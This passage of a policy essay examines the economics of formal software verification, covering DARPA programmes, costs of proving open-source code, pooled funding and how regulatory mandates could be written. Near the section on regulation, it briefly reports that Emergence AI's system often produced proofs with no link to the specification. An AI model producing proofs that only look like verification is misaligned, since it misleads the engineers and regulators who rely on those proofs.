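DARPA's 42-month PROVERS programme is meant to let ordinary software engineers use formal tools and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when code changes. According to DARPA's *PROVERS*, a red team imitates attackers and a separate research centre measures the results. Defense and Munitions reports that BAE Systems has a $6 million contract under the programme. At the base case's rate, that pays for about 34 person-years of work, about 1.5 times what seL4 and its proof took. Another team, led by Collins Aerospace, is building tools for systems that run on seL4.

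CN, a tool that checks C programs against properties an engineer writes down, improved a great deal during the PROVERS programme. Galois then used it to verify an existing Ethernet driver for a system already in use, because the schedule and budget were too tight to write a new driver in a language designed for proof. The engineers reconstructed a model of the device from a datasheet for similar Intel hardware, and the proof assumes that this model is correct. The example supports the case for verifying existing code, though Galois does not report what the work cost.

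DARPA began the programme assuming that repairing proofs would remain expensive. If agents like CryptoProver can write a new proof for a few hundred dollars, part of that problem may disappear without DARPA's help. AI progress similarly led ARIA to cancel its machine-learning competition. DARPA is also running pilot projects on military systems until 2028 to collect evidence on costs and benefits, which its earlier helicopter project did not publish. That evidence may remain useful for longer than the work on proof repair.

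Another DARPA programme, TRACTOR, aims to translate old C code into Rust automatically. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* lists it beside PROVERS. The translation would prevent most memory errors, but a Rust program can still compute the wrong answer. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, memory errors account for 70% of security vulnerabilities. If they also accounted for 70% of the risk in the base case, translation would provide $3,500 of the $5,000 benefit and leave $1,500 for a proof of correctness. The remaining benefit would still exceed $1,040, but only for buyers who expect to get at least 70% of it.

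The same essay proposes that funders pay for proofs of small, widely used open-source programs. All their users would benefit, but the cost would otherwise fall mainly on the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The essay estimates the work by assuming that it grows with the square of the number of lines, starting from 20 person-years for seL4's 10,000 lines. The table applies that rule to the essay's five candidates and compares the results with a flat rate of $4 a line, a hundredth of the base-case rate.

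| Program | What it does | Lines | Person-years without AI | Cost at $4 a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Runs virtual machines in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 500 | $200,000 |
| zlib | Compresses data | 55,000 | 605 | $220,000 |
| libcurl | Transfers files over the internet | 149,000 | 4,440 | $596,000 |
| KVM | Runs virtual machines on Linux | 150,000 | 4,500 | $600,000 |
| SQLite | Stores data in phones and browsers | 156,000 | 4,867 | $624,000 |

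All five would cost about $2.6 billion by the first method and $2.2 million by the second. According to the essay, AI would most plausibly speed up the work by a factor of three to ten over a few years, which would still leave a cost of at least $260 million. Anthropic's proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows its published format suggests that this estimate was too pessimistic. But a database such as SQLite has many more features to specify than a compression program, so $4 a line may be far too low for it. A funder could learn a lot by paying for one program before committing to all five.

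Companies might not pay for a proof of SQLite on their own, even at $624,000. If the proof were worth $5,000 to each company that uses SQLite, 125 companies could pay for it together, but each would do better to wait for the others to pay. A foundation or government does not have this problem. According to the essay, the OpenAI Foundation alone plans to commit up to billions of dollars to making society more resilient to AI, which could include funding such proofs.

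Funding a proof has little benefit if nobody uses the verified software. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but most people kept using OpenSSL. Applications written for OpenSSL would have had to be rewritten to use miTLS, because the two offer different functions. Funders can avoid this problem by paying for proofs of code people already run, with the maintainers' agreement and a budget for verifying later versions.

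A government could also promise to buy a product before it exists. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, to be paid only to companies that delivered suitable vaccines against pneumococcal disease. No agency appears to have made a similar promise for verified software. Such a promise would have been useful when proofs were expensive. If a proof cost $4 million and only 300 private customers would each pay $4,000 towards it, the maker would be $2.8 million short, and a promise to buy another 700 copies would cover the difference. If the proof cost $40,000, ten customers would cover it and the promise would be unnecessary. A promise could still help pay for the other software that a complete system needs. The carmaker NIO spent roughly 40 person-years, or $7 million at the base case's rate, on the parts of an operating system that seL4 lacks. An agency that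 promised to buy a complete system could give a company a reason to build those parts for everyone.

### Should governments intervene?

The economic case is strongest where the people who would suffer from a failure are not the customers, as with the DNA synthesis machine. A laboratory may fully understand the proof and still have no reason to buy it, so better information does not solve this. The case is also strong for shared open-source code such as SQLite, where each company can wait for others to pay.

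A panel at the 2026 seL4 Summit described a deadlock that could also justify government intervention. Investors will not pay to improve verification tools without a market, the market will not grow unless authorities require proof, and authorities will not require proof until the tools improve. This argument was more convincing before 2026, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have since improved the tools for their own reasons, without a mandate. The panel also worried about a shortage of qualified people, and that concern still applies to the experts who judge specifications.

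Critics of regulation have good evidence that companies tend to produce whatever paperwork a rule rewards. Vought said the attestation rule put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and makers once wrote documents for Orange Book evaluators that their own programmers never used. In the EU's draft, 50 documented warnings are enough to pass. Supporters of proof can rightly reply that a machine can recheck a proof but not a signature on a form, though a maker can still satisfy a vague rule with an empty theorem. Even with nobody trying to cheat a regulator, Emergence AI's system often proved code with no link to its specification.

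Rules can also go out of date. AI has changed proof-writing so quickly that a 2024 regulation built around a particular tool would now look odd. The EU's draft avoids this by calling for a sound tool without naming one. Specifications are harder to keep current because every new feature needs a new description, and a maker might leave out a useful feature to avoid a new approval.

A mandate would burden large companies less than small ones. If an official evaluation cost $500,000, a maker with 100,000 customers would add $5 to its price, while one with 100 customers would add $5,000. Cheaper proofs would not change this, because the expense is the evaluators' time. A government could pay for the evaluation itself, or publish a specification that several makers can use. Publicly funded proofs of open-source code would do more, especially for small firms, which could build on the proved components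 for free.

The money might also do more good elsewhere. Many organisations, including some that run water treatment plants, have very poor security and would gain more from installing updates promptly than from a proof about their compression software. A mandate for all software would waste a lot of money, because a small firm facing a typical incident gains only about $38 from a proof. This objection is weaker for a $220,000 project on zlib, which is already in the Linux kernel and a large number of devices.

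### Writing a mandate that works

A workable rule would name the property to prove rather than just require products to be "formally verified". Memory safety is the easiest property to require because it means nearly the same thing for every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each one. Functional correctness suits products with a published standard, such as ciphers. For other products, the regulator has to find a short rule that covers the harm it cares about most.

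| Product | What a rule could require | What the proof would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher library | The output matches the published standard | Secrets that leak through timing |
| Insulin pump | The controller never orders more than the set limit | Whether the limit suits the patient |
| DNA synthesis machine | The machine refuses every sequence on an official list | Dangerous sequences not on the list |
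| Chest X-ray program | Nothing that covers its main job | – |

A regulator should keep asking for clinical trials of the X-ray program. Each of the other three products has a short rule and could harm people who did not choose it. A legislature could start with products like those three and leave out text editors and games, where a failure seldom does much harm.

The rule also has to state which product the proof covers, or a maker could verify one version and sell another. In its guidance on embedded devices, MITRE recommends verified kernels but warns that the guarantee covers only the specified properties, and only for versions with particular settings on particular hardware. The regulator could require the maker to publish the theorem, the assumptions and the exact version, and to supply a proof that anyone can check. It could draw some of its guidance from DIN's *Functional safety of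 electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the German edition of an international specification for using mathematical techniques to establish exact properties of safety software.

Someone independent of the maker should approve the specification. If each maker wrote its own, the weakest would be the cheapest to satisfy. Officials working alone might repeat the Orange Book's mistake and require features that few customers want. Doctors, engineers and patients could agree on the rule for an insulin pump and on examples of doses it must allow and doses it must block. Verification experts would then turn the rule into logic and test it on deliberately broken programs. Such experts usually have something to gain. Andronick, for example, wrote the EU draft's clauses on formal verification and runs a company that sells it. Her clauses seem sensible, and without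 her there might have been none, but a regulator should also consult people who sell other methods.

Waivers and exceptions determine how much effect a mandate has, as the Pentagon found with Ada. But a rule with no waivers would make some products too slow or force them to drop too many features. The rule could grant a waiver to any maker that agrees to compensate everyone its product harms and to carry enough insurance to do so. In the base case, going without the proof would add $10,000 per copy to the maker's expected costs, so it would choose to spend $1,040 on the proof instead. For software whose failure costs a small firm $7,560, the waiver would add only about $76, so the maker would take it.
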